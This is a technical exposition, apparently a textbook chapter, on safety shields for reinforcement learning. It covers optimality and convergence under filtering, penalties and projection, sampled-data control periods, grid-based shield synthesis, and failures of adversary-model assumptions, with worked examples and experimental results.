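An agent learns an action's value by taking it, so a shield that blocks actions also limits what the agent can learn. Researchers disagree about whether this hurts learning. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022), in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an over-restrictive shield can keep an agent from exploring properly and finding its best policy. Others argue that a shield removes only dangerous actions the agent gains nothing by trying, so the agent has less to explore and learns faster.

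Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu (2024) argue in *Safety through Permissibility* that shielding can speed up learning by reducing what the agent has to explore. They assume that an unsafe action always ends the episode with the lowest possible reward. No optimal policy would then include one, so a shield could block all unsafe actions without ruling out an optimal policy. With four actions there are about a million possible ten-step sequences (4¹⁰), while with three there are about 59,000 (3¹⁰). To reduce exploration further, they also block safe actions that the designer knows can never be part of an optimal policy.

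Their assumption does not quite support the conclusion. Suppose every step gives a reward of -1, a crash gives -10 and ends the episode, and the goal is 20 steps away and gives no extra reward. Walking to the goal earns -20 in total and crashing at once earns only -10, so the agent's best policy is to crash. A shield that prevents this lowers the achievable reward, as it should. The shielded agent should therefore be compared with the best safe policy. It could fall short of that policy because learning goes wrong under the shield or the shield blocks an action the policy needs.

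### The shield and the environment as one MDP

Alshiekh and colleagues treat the shield and the environment as a single system to show that learning can still converge. Each state of this system is a pair (s, q) of the environment's state s and the shield's state q. If the shield lists the permitted actions, the combined system lacks the others. If the shield replaces blocked actions, then choosing a blocked action a in (s, q) has the transition probabilities and reward of the action the shield executes instead. Either way, the probabilities of the next pair depend only on the current pair and the agent's choice. The combined system is therefore also an MDP, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs converges on it too.

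The argument holds only if the learner sees the shield's state as well as the environment's. In the water tank, the command "open" works if the valve has been closed for three seconds, but the shield overrides it if the valve closed one second ago. To a learner that saw only the water level and the valve setting, the same action in the same situation would seem to have different effects. The learner does not need to be shown the shield's state if it follows from what the learner already sees, as when the only rule is never to share a cell with another robot and both positions are visible.

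The shield's rule for choosing replacements must also stay the same over time, though it may choose randomly with fixed probabilities. A shield that adapts breaks this condition while it is changing. In µlearning, the number of models to discard limits how many times the shield can change, so learning can still converge after the last change. A shield that recomputes its probabilities every thousand episodes may keep changing as long as data come in.

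Finally, the environment must be an MDP, so the other actors must respond to the same situation with the same probabilities throughout training. And the argument only extends existing convergence proofs to learning with a shield. Tabular Q-learning, which stores one estimate for each state and action, has such a proof, but most algorithms that use neural networks don't, with or without a shield.

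### Why a perfect shield costs nothing in the long run

Even if learning converges to the best policy the shield allows, that policy may be worse than the best safe policy without the shield. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the two are equally good if the shield is perfect.

They require the agent to avoid failure with probability 1. Let Ω be the largest set of states from which it can do so, which is the winning region when the opponent may choose any outcome that has a positive probability. Let A(s) be the actions in state s after which every possible next state lies in Ω. A perfect filter φ turns a proposed action a into an executed action φ(s, a) and has two properties:

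- φ(s, a) is always in A(s), so the filter never executes an unsafe action.
- φ(s, a) = a whenever a is in A(s), so the filter never changes a safe one.

This is a maximally permissive shield for the true environment. Three results hold if training starts in Ω, rewards are bounded, and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. The agent stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm. An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges with the filter in place. A policy within ε of the best in the filtered environment is also within ε of the best safe policy when run through the same filter.

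The proof of the last result compares two equations. In the filtered environment, the best achievable return V satisfies

V(s) = max over all a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′) | s, φ(s, a)] },

and for an agent that may only use safe actions it satisfies

V(s) = max over a in A(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′) | s, a] }.

By the first property of φ, φ(s, a) is always in A(s), and by the second, every member of A(s) equals φ(s, a) for some action a. Both equations therefore take the maximum over the same options, which makes them the same equation. It has only one solution, because applying the right-hand side to two different guesses for V multiplies the gap between them by at most γ. So the best return is the same in both cases. A policy run through the filter also earns the same return in the real environment as it did in the filtered one, because the executed actions are the same.

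The filter can substitute any safe action, so a poor fallback controller may slow learning but does not lower the final reward. The agent also needs no information about the filter.

Oh and colleagues conclude that safety filtering does not inevitably limit performance, and the proof supports this. Whether a particular shield does so depends on the second property. If the filter also blocks some safe actions, the first maximum is taken over a smaller set and V can be lower. A shield computed from a finite game is maximally permissive only relative to its abstraction, so the theorem applies in full only if the abstraction limits the other actors to things they might actually do.

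### A short route and a detour

Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for taking a short route past a loading bay where a forklift works, and 6 for taking a detour. The forklift driver always waits for the robot to pass. But in the shield's adversary model, the forklift can pull out at any moment, and the passage is too narrow for the robot to escape. The short route therefore leaves the winning region, and the shield blocks it.

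Whenever the robot chooses the short route, the shield sends it on the detour and it earns a reward of 6. It learns that both choices are worth 6, which is correct in the shielded environment. The best safe policy takes the short route and earns 10. Longer training, a larger network or a better algorithm cannot close this gap, because the robot never takes the short route during training.

The designer can recover some of the lost reward by making the adversary model more precise. If the model includes the forklift's top speed and position, the shield can allow the short route whenever the forklift is far enough away. If that happens on half of all trips, the average reward rises from 6 to 8.

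Now suppose the driver does pull out once in a thousand trips. No policy that uses the short route is then safe with probability 1, so the best safe policy earns 6, and by the theorem's standard the shield loses nothing. The agent forgoes the extra 4 to rule out a crash. If a crash has a reward of −c, the short route earns 0.999 × 10 − 0.001 × c on average, which is more than 6 when c is below 3,990. A designer who considers a crash worse than that should prefer the shield.

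The two cases look almost the same in the data. After a thousand trips without an incident, the true rate could still be about three in a thousand. Whether the 4 per trip lost to the shield is wasted or improves safety therefore depends on an assumption about the driver that experience can hardly test.

### When the other actor learns too

The theorem also holds only if the environment does not change, but people change their behavior once they know the robot. Suppose the designer widens the passage so that the robot can always stop and back out. The shield now permits the short route, which earns 10 if the driver waits and 3 if the robot has to retreat. At first, drivers wait nine times out of ten, so the route earns 9.3 on average and the robot learns to take it. After some weeks, drivers notice that the robot always gives way, and they wait only two times out of ten. The route now earns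 4.4 on average, less than the detour, but the robot's estimates still reflect the earlier weeks.

The robot remains safe, because the adversary model already allowed the driver to pull out every time, but the results about convergence and optimality no longer apply. If the drivers settle into their new habit, the environment is fixed again and the robot can learn that the detour is better. If they keep adjusting to the robot, there may be no fixed policy for it to converge to. A cautious shield can encourage this, since drivers can easily exploit a robot that reliably gives way.

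### What happened in training

Oh and colleagues tested their theorem in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. A two-wheel-drive car had to reach a goal inside a walled square with four pillars, or drive as fast as possible along a circle inside a walled square. The car observed 72 quantities in the first task and 40 in the second, too many for an exact filter, so the researchers learned a safety value and a fallback controller in simulation. One filter relied directly on the learned value. A second, the rollout filter, simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback controller. It allowed the action only if the car came almost to a stop, since a stationary car among fixed obstacles is safe.

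Over five training runs in each task, the rollout filter prevented every violation. The value filter allowed some, but fewer than either ordinary learning in which a crash ended the episode or a method that limits the expected number of violations. Both filtered agents ended with at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

In the circle task, the agent with the rollout filter also learned much faster than the others and ended with a higher reward. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward for speed pushes the car towards the wall, so an unfiltered agent wastes many attempts hitting it. In the goal task, where the shortest path is often free of obstacles, the filter made little difference to the speed of learning. An unfiltered agent can choose every policy that a filtered one can, so its lower final reward in the circle task means that it did not find its best policy.

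The gain in learning speed also leaves out the training of the filter. Its fallback controller took 2 million simulated steps to train, compared with 100,000 for the goal task and 150,000 for the circle task. A designer can reuse a filter for many tasks in the same surroundings, which spreads that training across them, but for a single task the filter took more training than the task itself. Nothing in these tasks moved except the car, so the filter never had to allow for another actor.

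Pranger and Könighofer compared agents with and without a shield in a grid with an adversary. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, lost 1 when caught and lost 0.01 for every step. Over five runs, the unshielded agent's average reward stayed low, and the adversary caught it more often as training went on. The shielded agent soon did well.

This adversary followed a fixed patrol route, but the shield's model let it move freely. The shield may therefore have blocked safe shortcuts, like the one past the forklift. The experiment cannot show whether this hurt performance, because it compares the shielded agent with one that never learned to avoid capture, not with the best safe policy. It does show that an agent can still solve a task under a shield built for a much stronger adversary.

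A shield helps learning more when an unshielded agent would suffer more from its mistakes. In experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded and unshielded agents both learned the best policy for the water tank, but the shielded ones needed much less time. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented safety violations and left learning performance unchanged.

Könighofer and colleagues tested a probabilistic shield in a two-player version of Snake. Each player steers a snake through a maze and wins by eating all the apples of its colour first or by cutting off the other snake. At every crossing, the shield computed each corridor's risk of a collision within the next 15 steps and blocked the riskier corridors. Against a previously trained opponent, a simple learning agent with the shield won 96 of 100 games, while an agent trained without one won 54. But both agents observed only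 the distance to the next apple. The unshielded agent could not have learned to avoid a snake it did not see, so much of the difference came from information that only the shield had.

A more capable agent, which observed the whole board, also earned more during training with a shield than without one. Among agents of this type that received a penalty for blocked actions, the one whose shield tolerated a collision risk of at most 1 per cent did slightly worse than the one whose shield tolerated 50 per cent. The strict shield kept its snake away from apples whenever there was a slight risk, which gave the opponent time to finish first. This result, from the game in which the other player competes, is the clearest evidence in these experiments that a shield can reduce reward.

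With physical robots, the agent's learned behavior can conflict with the shield. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, trained controllers to fly a small quadrotor along a path within set limits. Their filter plans ahead and makes the smallest correction that leaves a safe way to continue. A controller trained without the filter followed the path poorly once the filter was on. Such a controller can chatter, repeatedly pushing against a limit while the filter pushes it back. The controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly and stayed closer to the path.

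Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also found that training with the filter took less data, and that it involved no violations when they drew starting states at random and kept only those from which the filter could find a safe plan. They did this because a drone can start an episode inside the limits but be flying towards one of them too fast for any controller to stop it.

### What to record for a blocked action

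When a shield replaces an action, the learner still needs a reward to record for the action it proposed. In the earlier robot example, the shield replaces the short route with the detour.

The learner can record the reward it received, so that proposing the short route is worth 6. Both choices then look equally good, and the robot may propose the short route forever. This does no harm while the shield is on, but Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the final policy is likely to contain unsafe actions.

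Alternatively, the learner can credit the 6 only to the detour, which the robot took. Its estimate for the short route then stays at its initial value, and if that value is high, the robot keeps proposing the short route. Only off-policy algorithms can use this method, because they can learn from actions that another policy chose. On-policy algorithms learn only from their own choices, so they have to record the proposed action.

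The designer can also subtract a penalty for each correction. With a penalty of 1, proposing the short route is worth 5 and proposing the detour is worth 6, so the robot learns to propose the detour. In theory, the penalty does not lower the best achievable reward, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the replacement action itself. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore expect an agent trained this way to converge to a policy that never needs correcting. They add that in practice the result depends on the size of the penalty, and the learned policy is not guaranteed to be safe.

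Penalties can also hurt learning when training is limited. In the grid with a second robot, no agent with penalties found the best path. But in Snake, when the shield was lenient, agents that lost 100 points for every blocked action earned slightly more during training than an agent without penalties.

### The nearest safe action is not always the best

When actions are continuous, such as speeds, a shield commonly replaces a forbidden action with the closest permitted one, called its projection. Suppose a robot has to cross the path of another vehicle. At 1 metre per second or less it passes behind the vehicle, at 2 or more it passes in front, and at any speed in between they collide. A learner that has driven only at safe speeds has to guess the rewards for the speeds in between. Say it correctly expects a reward of 5 at a speed of 1 and 8 at a speed of 2, but guesses 10 at 1.4. It proposes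 1.4, and the shield replaces this with 1, the nearest safe speed. The robot then receives 5, when it could have received 8 by driving at 2.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020) show that projection generally disrupts Q-learning. They propose choosing the permitted action with the highest estimated value, which gives the best safe policy if the estimates are correct for all safe actions. The learner must apply the same restriction when it updates its estimates, because they would otherwise include the value of future actions it will never take.

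This is consistent with the theorem of Oh and colleagues, which allows a filter to project actions. In their setting, the learner records a reward of 5 for proposing 1.4 and soon prefers to propose 2. The loss arises when the learner ignores the projection. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) compares treating the projection as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, with treating it as part of the policy.

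Projection also causes action aliasing, in which many proposed actions lead to the same executed action. Suppose a robot may move sideways at no more than 1 metre per second. If its policy proposes 1.5 sideways and 0.2 forward, the filter executes 1 and 0.2. It would execute the same action if the policy proposed 1.6 sideways. Policy-gradient algorithms improve a policy by finding out which small change would raise the reward, but here a small change in the proposed sideways speed has no effect.

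If a shield limits a robot's sideways speed, a learning algorithm that ignores the limit may keep raising the proposed sideways speed, on the assumption that the robot actually goes faster. Gros and colleagues correct this error by multiplying the policy's gradient by a matrix M. For a straight limit like this one, M removes the part of a change that points across the limit and keeps the part that runs along it, so only the change in forward speed counts. If the limits leave no freedom in any direction, M is zero and the agent learns nothing from that state.

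A suitable penalty can restart learning. If the penalty is the square of the correction, it is 0.25 at a proposed speed of 1.5 and shrinks as the proposed speed falls towards 1, which gives the algorithm a direction to follow. A constant penalty gives no direction because it is the same at 1.5 and at 1.4. This may be why Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with the squared correction.

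### What happens when the shield comes off

Könighofer and colleagues also tested what their Snake agents had learned about safety by taking the shield away. They trained four agents with rewards that encouraged them to cut off the other snake, which means getting dangerously close to it. Each trained agent then played 1,000 games without a shield and 1,000 with a strict one:

| Training | Games won without shield | Games won with shield | Average reward without shield | Average reward with shield |
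|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 | 78.1 | 96.0 |
| Strict shield, no penalty | 698 | 906 | 39.1 | 93.3 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 | 60.3 | 97.5 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 | 45.1 | 96.9 |

During training, the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded one. In the final games, all four agents did about equally well when they played with a shield, and the differences in wins are small enough to be chance. When they played without a shield, the agent that had trained without one was clearly the best. It had collided often enough to learn what to avoid, while the others had relied on the shield.

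Penalties reduced this dependence but did not remove it. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that the agent struggles to interpret a penalty for an action that could lead to a collision several steps later. An unshielded agent receives its penalty at the collision itself, where the cause is easier to find. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), which compared several kinds of filter and learning algorithm, also concludes that training with a filter always risks dependence. On-policy algorithms gained more from such training than off-policy ones, and a well-defined reward function was essential.

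The Snake agent that trained without a shield won about as many games when given one afterwards as the agents that had trained with one. But the quadrotor flew badly when its filter was added only after training. A likely reason is that the Snake shield only removes some corridors from a short list, so the agent can take its next-best choice. The quadrotor's filter alters a stream of finely tuned commands, each chosen on the assumption that the previous ones took effect.

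An agent's dependence on its shield is harmless as long as the same shield stays on, which Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues assume and the theorem of Oh and colleagues requires. But a shield can stop working when a sensor fails, and an engineer may switch it off because it brakes too often. The agent then faces dangers that never came up in training. To prepare for this, a designer could let the agent train without a shield part of the time in a simulator, where crashes cause no damage, though the agent would learn more slowly.

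## What is lost when a continuous-time strategy is executed in discrete steps?

Even a shield that is always on acts only once per control period, whereas a strategy computed in continuous time, for example from the safety value function, may change its action at any instant. Continuous-time models ignore that feedback is periodic, and discrete-time models ignore what happens between samples (Mitchell, 2016). According to *Safety of Sampled-Data Systems with Control Barrier Functions*, a controller designed in continuous time can violate safety on real hardware because the hardware updates its action only at discrete times.

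### The distance covered before the next decision

A car driving at speed v towards a stationary obstacle can accelerate at up to A and brake at b. With continuous control, it could drive as it liked until the distance had shrunk to v²/(2b) and then brake. If it decides only once every ε seconds, the shield must check whether the car could still stop in time after accelerating for the whole period.

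Kabra and colleagues' train had to pass the same check. If we expand the square in the train's guard and collect the terms that contain ε, the car may accelerate only if

distance ≥ v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv).

The first term is the stopping distance at the current speed. The second is the distance covered during the period, multiplied by 1 + A/b because the car must also brake to lose the speed it has gained. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) used a theorem prover to prove that a robot following this rule never hits a stationary obstacle, on straight or circular paths and for all values of the parameters. The proof needs an upper limit on ε, because otherwise the controller might never run again.

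The next table uses v = 20 metres per second, A = 2 and b = 5. The last column gives the crash speed if the shield ignores the second term and lets the car accelerate at a distance of 40 metres.

| Control period | Distance needed to accelerate | Impact speed if the shield ignores the period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 m | no impact |
| 0.1 s | 42.8 m | 5.3 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 54.4 m | 12.0 m/s |
| 1 s | 69.4 m | 17.1 m/s |

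With a decision period of one second, the car is 19 metres from the obstacle at its next decision but needs 48.4 metres to stop. It hits the obstacle at about 62 kilometres per hour, although every action passed the continuous-time check.

Including the control-period term makes the car safe but blocks actions that a car with continuous control could take. Between 40 and 69.4 metres, the car with the one-second period may not accelerate fully. The simplest model of Mitsch and colleagues allows only full acceleration or full braking, so the car must brake fully. A refined version replaces the maximum acceleration, A, with the proposed acceleration. Coasting requires 60 metres and braking at 2 metres per second squared requires 51.4, so at 55 metres the car can brake gently.

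The refined version needs a separate rule for a car that would stop within the period. Suppose a car is moving at 1 metre per second and the proposed action is to brake at 4 metres per second squared for one second. Under the formula, the car would stop after a quarter of a second and then reverse, which gives a required distance of −0.1 metres. A real car would roll 0.125 metres and stay stopped, so the rule must use that distance.

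### Obstacles that keep moving, and late measurements

If the obstacle can move at up to speed V, it can approach during the whole period and while the car brakes, so Mitsch and colleagues add V(ε + (v + Aε)/b) to the distance. For a pedestrian walking towards the car at 2 metres per second, this adds 8 metres with continuous control and 10.8 metres with a one-second period. As with the robot in the corridor, the guarantee is only that the car is stationary if contact occurs.

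In the first model, a moving obstacle can choose a new velocity only when the robot makes a decision. Real pedestrians can change velocity at any time, so a later model lets the obstacle turn or change speed any number of times between decisions. The robot needs no extra distance to stay safe, because a person who zigzags at top speed never gets farther than one who walks straight at the same speed.

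In these models ε also includes sensor delay, actuator delay and computing time. Suppose a car makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and each command takes effect 0.1 seconds after the measurement it is based on. The car may then accelerate for 0.2 seconds after a measurement before a command based on the next one takes effect. At 20 metres per second it therefore needs 45.7 metres instead of 42.8. Measurement errors increase this distance further. For example, a speedometer that may read half a metre per second too low adds about 2 metres.

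### Games with held actions

A car that has started to brake can keep braking until it stops, so the control period does not change the winning region against a stationary obstacle. That region is every state with a distance of at least v²/(2b). Here, a longer period only reduces the number of states in which the agent may choose freely. If the agent has to change its action to stay safe, a longer period can also shrink the winning region, as in the corridor where a robot that decided too rarely would miss the opening.

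*Safety Preserving Control Synthesis for Sampled Data Systems* (Mitchell, Kaynama and colleagues, 2013) shows how to compute the winning region when the controller acts on periodic samples of the state. In this game, the controller sees the state every δ seconds and must hold one control until the next sample, while its opponent can vary the disturbance at any time. The opponent has a greater advantage than in the continuous game because it knows the control for a whole period ahead, rather than only the current control.

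The algorithm resembles the removal of losing states from a finite game:

1. It starts with the set K₀ of all states that satisfy the safety constraint.
2. It finds every pair of a state x and a control u such that holding u for one period keeps the system in K₀ at every instant, whatever the disturbance does.
3. It keeps the states that appear in at least one such pair and calls this set K₁.
4. It repeats the process with K₁ in place of K₀, and so on. If the set stops shrinking, the controller can keep the system in it for ever.

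A last computation finds the states from which the system will stay in the final set for one period under any control and any disturbance. In those states, the shield lets the agent use any control. Elsewhere in the set, it permits only the controls that passed the check in step 2.

Mitchell and colleagues studied discrete-time control of a cart that must stay within 4.5 units of the origin and below a speed of 2. The effect of its motor varies with position, so a command that slows the cart in one place speeds it up half a unit farther on. A continuous-time controller can always choose the command that slows the cart. If the controller chooses only once every 0.3 time units, a cart at top speed travels 0.6 units between decisions, and a braking command can become an accelerating one before the controller can change it. The researchers computed the region from which the cart can be kept within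 its limits for decision periods of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, and found that the cart became harder to control as the period grew.

The algorithm can also discard safe states, because it requires the system to stay inside the previous set throughout the period, including when the controller makes no decision. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a point that sinks at a constant speed through a Y-shaped region, and a controller that can steer it sideways every 2 seconds. A point that starts 4 units up the right arm reaches the junction just as a decision is due, turns straight down and stays safe forever. On the way, it passes a place 1 unit above the junction. A point that started a period there would overshoot the stem before its next decision, so the algorithm discards the whole path, even though the original point never starts a period there.

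*An Improved Algorithm for Robust Safety Analysis of Sampled Data Systems* (Mitchell and Kaynama, 2015) gives a more accurate method that also allows for samples arriving slightly early or late. The paper demonstrates it on a three-dimensional model of a quadrotor holding its altitude.

The method based on the Hamilton–Jacobi equation still needs a grid over the state variables. Its computed result is also not a proof of safety, because the software Mitchell and colleagues used does not round errors to the safe side. They chose that software because it was convenient and had been accurate in practice. Their alternative represents sets as ellipsoids, which scales much better but requires linear equations of motion and gives a less accurate region. For linear systems, *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin,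 2014) builds the safe set from sampled points and applies the method to a twelve-dimensional flight problem.

### Switching back and forth at the boundary

According to Mitchell and colleagues, strategies that intervene only at the edge of the winning region are "impossible to implement" because they require knowing the state at every moment. The usual fix is to intervene slightly earlier, but this can make the agent switch back and forth.

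The robot in the earlier example can move at 1 metre per second, and the person can walk at 0.5. With a decision every 0.1 seconds, the filter must command full retreat once the spare distance falls to 0.15 metres. If the person stands still while the agent tries to get past, the agent drives forward from a spare distance of 0.2 metres to 0.1, the filter sends it back to 0.2, and the cycle repeats. The robot reverses direction ten times a second, which wears out its motors and unsettles the person. Shortening the time between decisions makes the jerks smaller but more frequent.

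A shield can avoid this by checking whether each action is safe for the whole time it is held. Holding a speed u for 0.1 seconds is safe if the spare distance x satisfies x + 0.1(u − 0.5) ≥ 0, where u is positive when the robot retreats. With 0.05 metres to spare, the robot may stand still but not advance. If the shield always picks the permitted speed closest to the agent's choice, the robot comes to rest 0.05 metres from the limit, which is how far the person could walk before the next decision.

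Mitchell and colleagues describe stricter rules for states near the edge of the safe set. The shield can permit only controls that leave the system at least as far from the edge at the next sample, or only the control that takes it deepest inside the set. The second rule soon lets the agent choose freely again, but an agent that keeps heading for the edge would then swing back and forth over a longer distance.

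### Dividing the state space into cells

Engineers can avoid both the equation and the proof by cutting the state space into cells and playing a finite game on them. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses this approach for systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps. In its running example, a player decides every 0.1 seconds whether to hit a bouncing ball downwards, which works only when the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce removes a random 3 to 15 per cent of the ball's speed. The player loses when the ball has almost come to rest on the ground.

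The agent receives a penalty of 1 for each hit and 1,000 for losing the ball. An agent trained without a shield needed about 48 hits in two minutes, but its strategy was still not safe.

A state is the ball's height and velocity, and a cell is a small square of states. In each round the agent picks an action, and the opponent picks any cell the ball could reach after one period from some state in the current cell. The opponent therefore chooses both the random loss of speed and the ball's exact state within the cell. An algorithm removes losing cells round by round, as in any finite game. Brorholt and colleagues prove that a strategy that wins on the cells is safe for the real ball, provided the list of reachable cells is complete.

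Their definition of a safe run covers only the states at decision times. The designer must therefore make a violation permanent in the model, as it is for a ball that has stopped. Otherwise a car at 20 metres per second with a one-second period could pass through a parked van between two decisions and the run would still count as safe.

The difficult step is finding the reachable cells, which no algorithm can do exactly for nonlinear systems in general. The tool JuliaReach can compute a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state, but it must do so for each cell and action. Brorholt and colleagues instead place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, simulate one period from each point and record the cells where the simulations end. They either treat randomness as another dimension to sample or use its worst value, such as the greatest loss of speed at a bounce.

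Each of the resulting shields was tested for a million episodes with an agent that acted at random, because a trained agent might rarely challenge the shield.

| Method | Cell width | Time to compute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, n = 2 | 0.02 | 1 min 50 s | unsafe run found |
| Simulation, n = 4 | 0.02 | 2 min 14 s | no unsafe run |
| Simulation, n = 4 | 0.01 | 19 min | no unsafe run |
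| Simulation, n = 16 | 0.01 | 56 min 32 s | no unsafe run |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 0.01 | 24 h 30 min | no safe strategy found from the start |
| JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 0.01 | 41 h 5 min | safe by construction |

There were 3.6 million cells when each was 0.01 wide. JuliaReach could not find a safe strategy with cells 0.02 wide, possibly because its sets were too large. The two methods' strategies largely agreed, though JuliaReach's was slightly more cautious.

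### Why a million safe runs are not a proof

If the simulator is accurate, simulation can miss reachable cells but never adds unreachable ones. Two sample points may land in cells on either side of a third cell, which points between them would have reached. If that third cell is unsafe, the game wrongly permits the action. JuliaReach instead includes unreachable cells, which gives the opponent moves that are not actually possible. This can make the shield too strict but never unsafe.

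Brorholt and colleagues give two reasons why their shields were safe anyway. First, the simulated list of reachable cells can be made very accurate. With three points per dimension, it contained more than 99 per cent of randomly checked transitions. Second, working with whole cells leaves some safety margin, because the opponent may place the ball anywhere in a cell.

A million runs without a failure rule out, at 99 per cent confidence, a failure rate above about five in a million, but only for a random agent in an environment that also moves at random. A trained agent that avoids unnecessary hits by waiting until the last moment would spend more time near the edge of the safe region, where a missing transition does the most harm. An opponent who looks for weaknesses would also keep the system near that edge more often. In the cruise control task, the car ahead can brake, accelerate and even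 reverse freely, but a driver who does so at random is a much weaker test than one who wants a crash.

One of their results shows that a shield can pass a test without being proven safe. For an electrical converter that must hold its output within half a volt of 15 volts, they computed a shield using coarse cells and two points per dimension, and it passed. With three or four points, the algorithm found no safe strategy from the starting state. Adding points can only reveal moves the opponent has on that grid, so the first shield was not a winning strategy in the full game on cells. The converter may still have been safe under that shield, but the game did not prove it.

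### Shielding before or after training

Brorholt and colleagues also compared pre-shielding with post-shielding on five tasks, and the pre-shielded agents did better. For the ball, pre-shielding produced a simpler strategy and faster learning, because the agent never explored the unsafe region.

In the cruise control task, where the car must follow the one ahead as closely as possible, the post-shielded agent had a cost of 11,371 when the shield chose at random among the permitted replacement actions. Choosing replacements to minimise cost lowered this to 10,768 but increased interventions by 29 per cent. Choosing them according to the agent's own preferences gave a cost of 11,493. The pre-shielded agent, which trained with the shield, had a cost of 6,912. The choice of replacement action therefore mattered far less than training with the shield. The quadrotor likewise flew badly when its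 filter was added only after training.

### Irregular periods and smaller shields

*UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) turned the method into an automatic tool. The tool simulates until the agent's next choice, however long that takes, so the control period need not be constant. When the player of the ball game could act after any interval between 0.05 and 0.1 seconds, the tool produced a slightly different shield. The tool draws random outcomes from their distribution instead of sampling them systematically. This suits more kinds of model but can miss rare events, a risk the user can reduce by repeating the draws.

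A shield with millions of cells may not fit on the small computer inside a machine. The tool includes an algorithm that merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into larger rectangles. For the ball, it reduced 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions in 53 seconds without changing the shield's decisions. None of 10,000 test runs was unsafe, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 2,000.

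The designer cannot simply start with larger cells, because a coarser grid made the ball's shield stricter or left no safe action at all. It helps to replace height with mechanical energy as one of the grid's two coordinates. Energy stays constant while the ball is in the air, so coarse cells lose much less information. With this change, the tool needed only 1,300 cells and 5 seconds, and merging reduced the shield to 79 regions. A person still had to identify energy as the right quantity, just as a person had to find the surplus for the car-following proof.

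## What remains of the guarantee when the model of other actors is wrong?

Every guarantee described so far, whether it comes from a finite game, a safety value function or a machine-checked proof, holds only if the other actors and disturbances stay within the adversary model. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, write this as the implication Ass → Gua, where Ass stands for the assumptions about the environment and Gua for the controller's guarantees. The implication is true whenever Ass is false, so a controller that crashes after someone breaks an assumption meets its specification just as well as one that avoids the crash.

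### Too many moves, too few, or the wrong motive

If the model allows moves that the other actors never make, the shield is safe but blocks more actions than it needs to, as it did with the forklift whose driver always waited. If the model leaves out a move that someone does make, there is no guarantee, even if the rest of the model is accurate.

Leung and colleagues assumed instant steering, which made their model both too pessimistic about the other driver and too optimistic about their own car. Seo and Bajcsy show the same two errors with a toy car whose steering can reverse. Under a model that leaves out the reversal, a right turn counts as safe even though it can hit the obstacle. If the model includes the reversal but also allows implausible outcomes, it wrongly classifies driving straight as unsafe.

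A shield's guarantee usually holds even if the model is wrong about other actors' motives. In a safety game, the opponent tries to cause a collision, while a real driver may brake hard because a dog has run into the road. A winning strategy is safe against every sequence of moves the model allows, whatever the driver's reasons for making them.

A shield's guarantee depends on other actors' motives if the designer used those motives to rule out some of their moves. In rational synthesis, a program computes strategies for all participants, on the assumption that none will abandon theirs unless they gain by it. Bloem and colleagues object that the resulting system may fail when another participant changes its behaviour, even if the new behaviour still meets that participant's own specification. If the designer assumes that drivers want to avoid damaging their own cars, the shield has no guarantee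 against a driver who crashes on purpose to claim insurance.

### What a finite shield does after a violation

In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, a single "paradise state" stands for all violations of the abstraction, and the agent always wins from it. The shield permits every action that leads to a winning state. Every action in the paradise state leads back to it, so after a violation the shield permits every action.

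Suppose a pipe the designer did not know about adds an extra litre to the hot-water tank during one second, so the level goes from 50 to 53 instead of at most 52. The tank is in no danger, but the abstraction has failed, and from then on the shield will let the agent open the valve even at 99 litres.

Bloem and colleagues give the example of a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 planes arriving at once. When the 101st arrives, it may stop serving all the planes, although it could have made just one wait.

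The agent can itself cause the other actors to violate the model's assumptions. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win if none of his players gets injured, then injures one himself. Suppose that in a robot's abstraction, cyclists always stay at least a metre away from it. If the robot drives at a cyclist who is up against a wall, she has no permitted move left, so the robot wins the safety game.

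A designer can guard against this by checking that the other actors can keep to the assumption whatever the agent does, which means solving the game with the roles swapped. A limit on the leader's braking passes this test because the leader can always brake less hard, but the assumption about the cyclist fails.

### A leader that brakes too hard

Suppose two cars are driving at 20 metres per second, 5 metres apart. The follower brakes at 5 metres per second squared and assumes the leader brakes no harder than that. If the follower reacts instantly, the formula gives a safe gap of zero, so 5 metres looks more than sufficient.

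The leader then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Even if the follower brakes at the same moment, the gap after t seconds is 5 − 1.5t² metres, because the leader slows by 3 metres per second more each second than the follower. The cars collide after about 1.8 seconds, at a closing speed of about 5.5 metres per second (20 kilometres per hour). The follower would have needed a gap of 15 metres to avoid the collision.

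The outcome depends on how far the leader exceeds the limit:

| Leader's braking | Outcome if the follower brakes at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | both stop, 5 m apart |
| 5.5 m/s² | both stop, 1.4 m apart |
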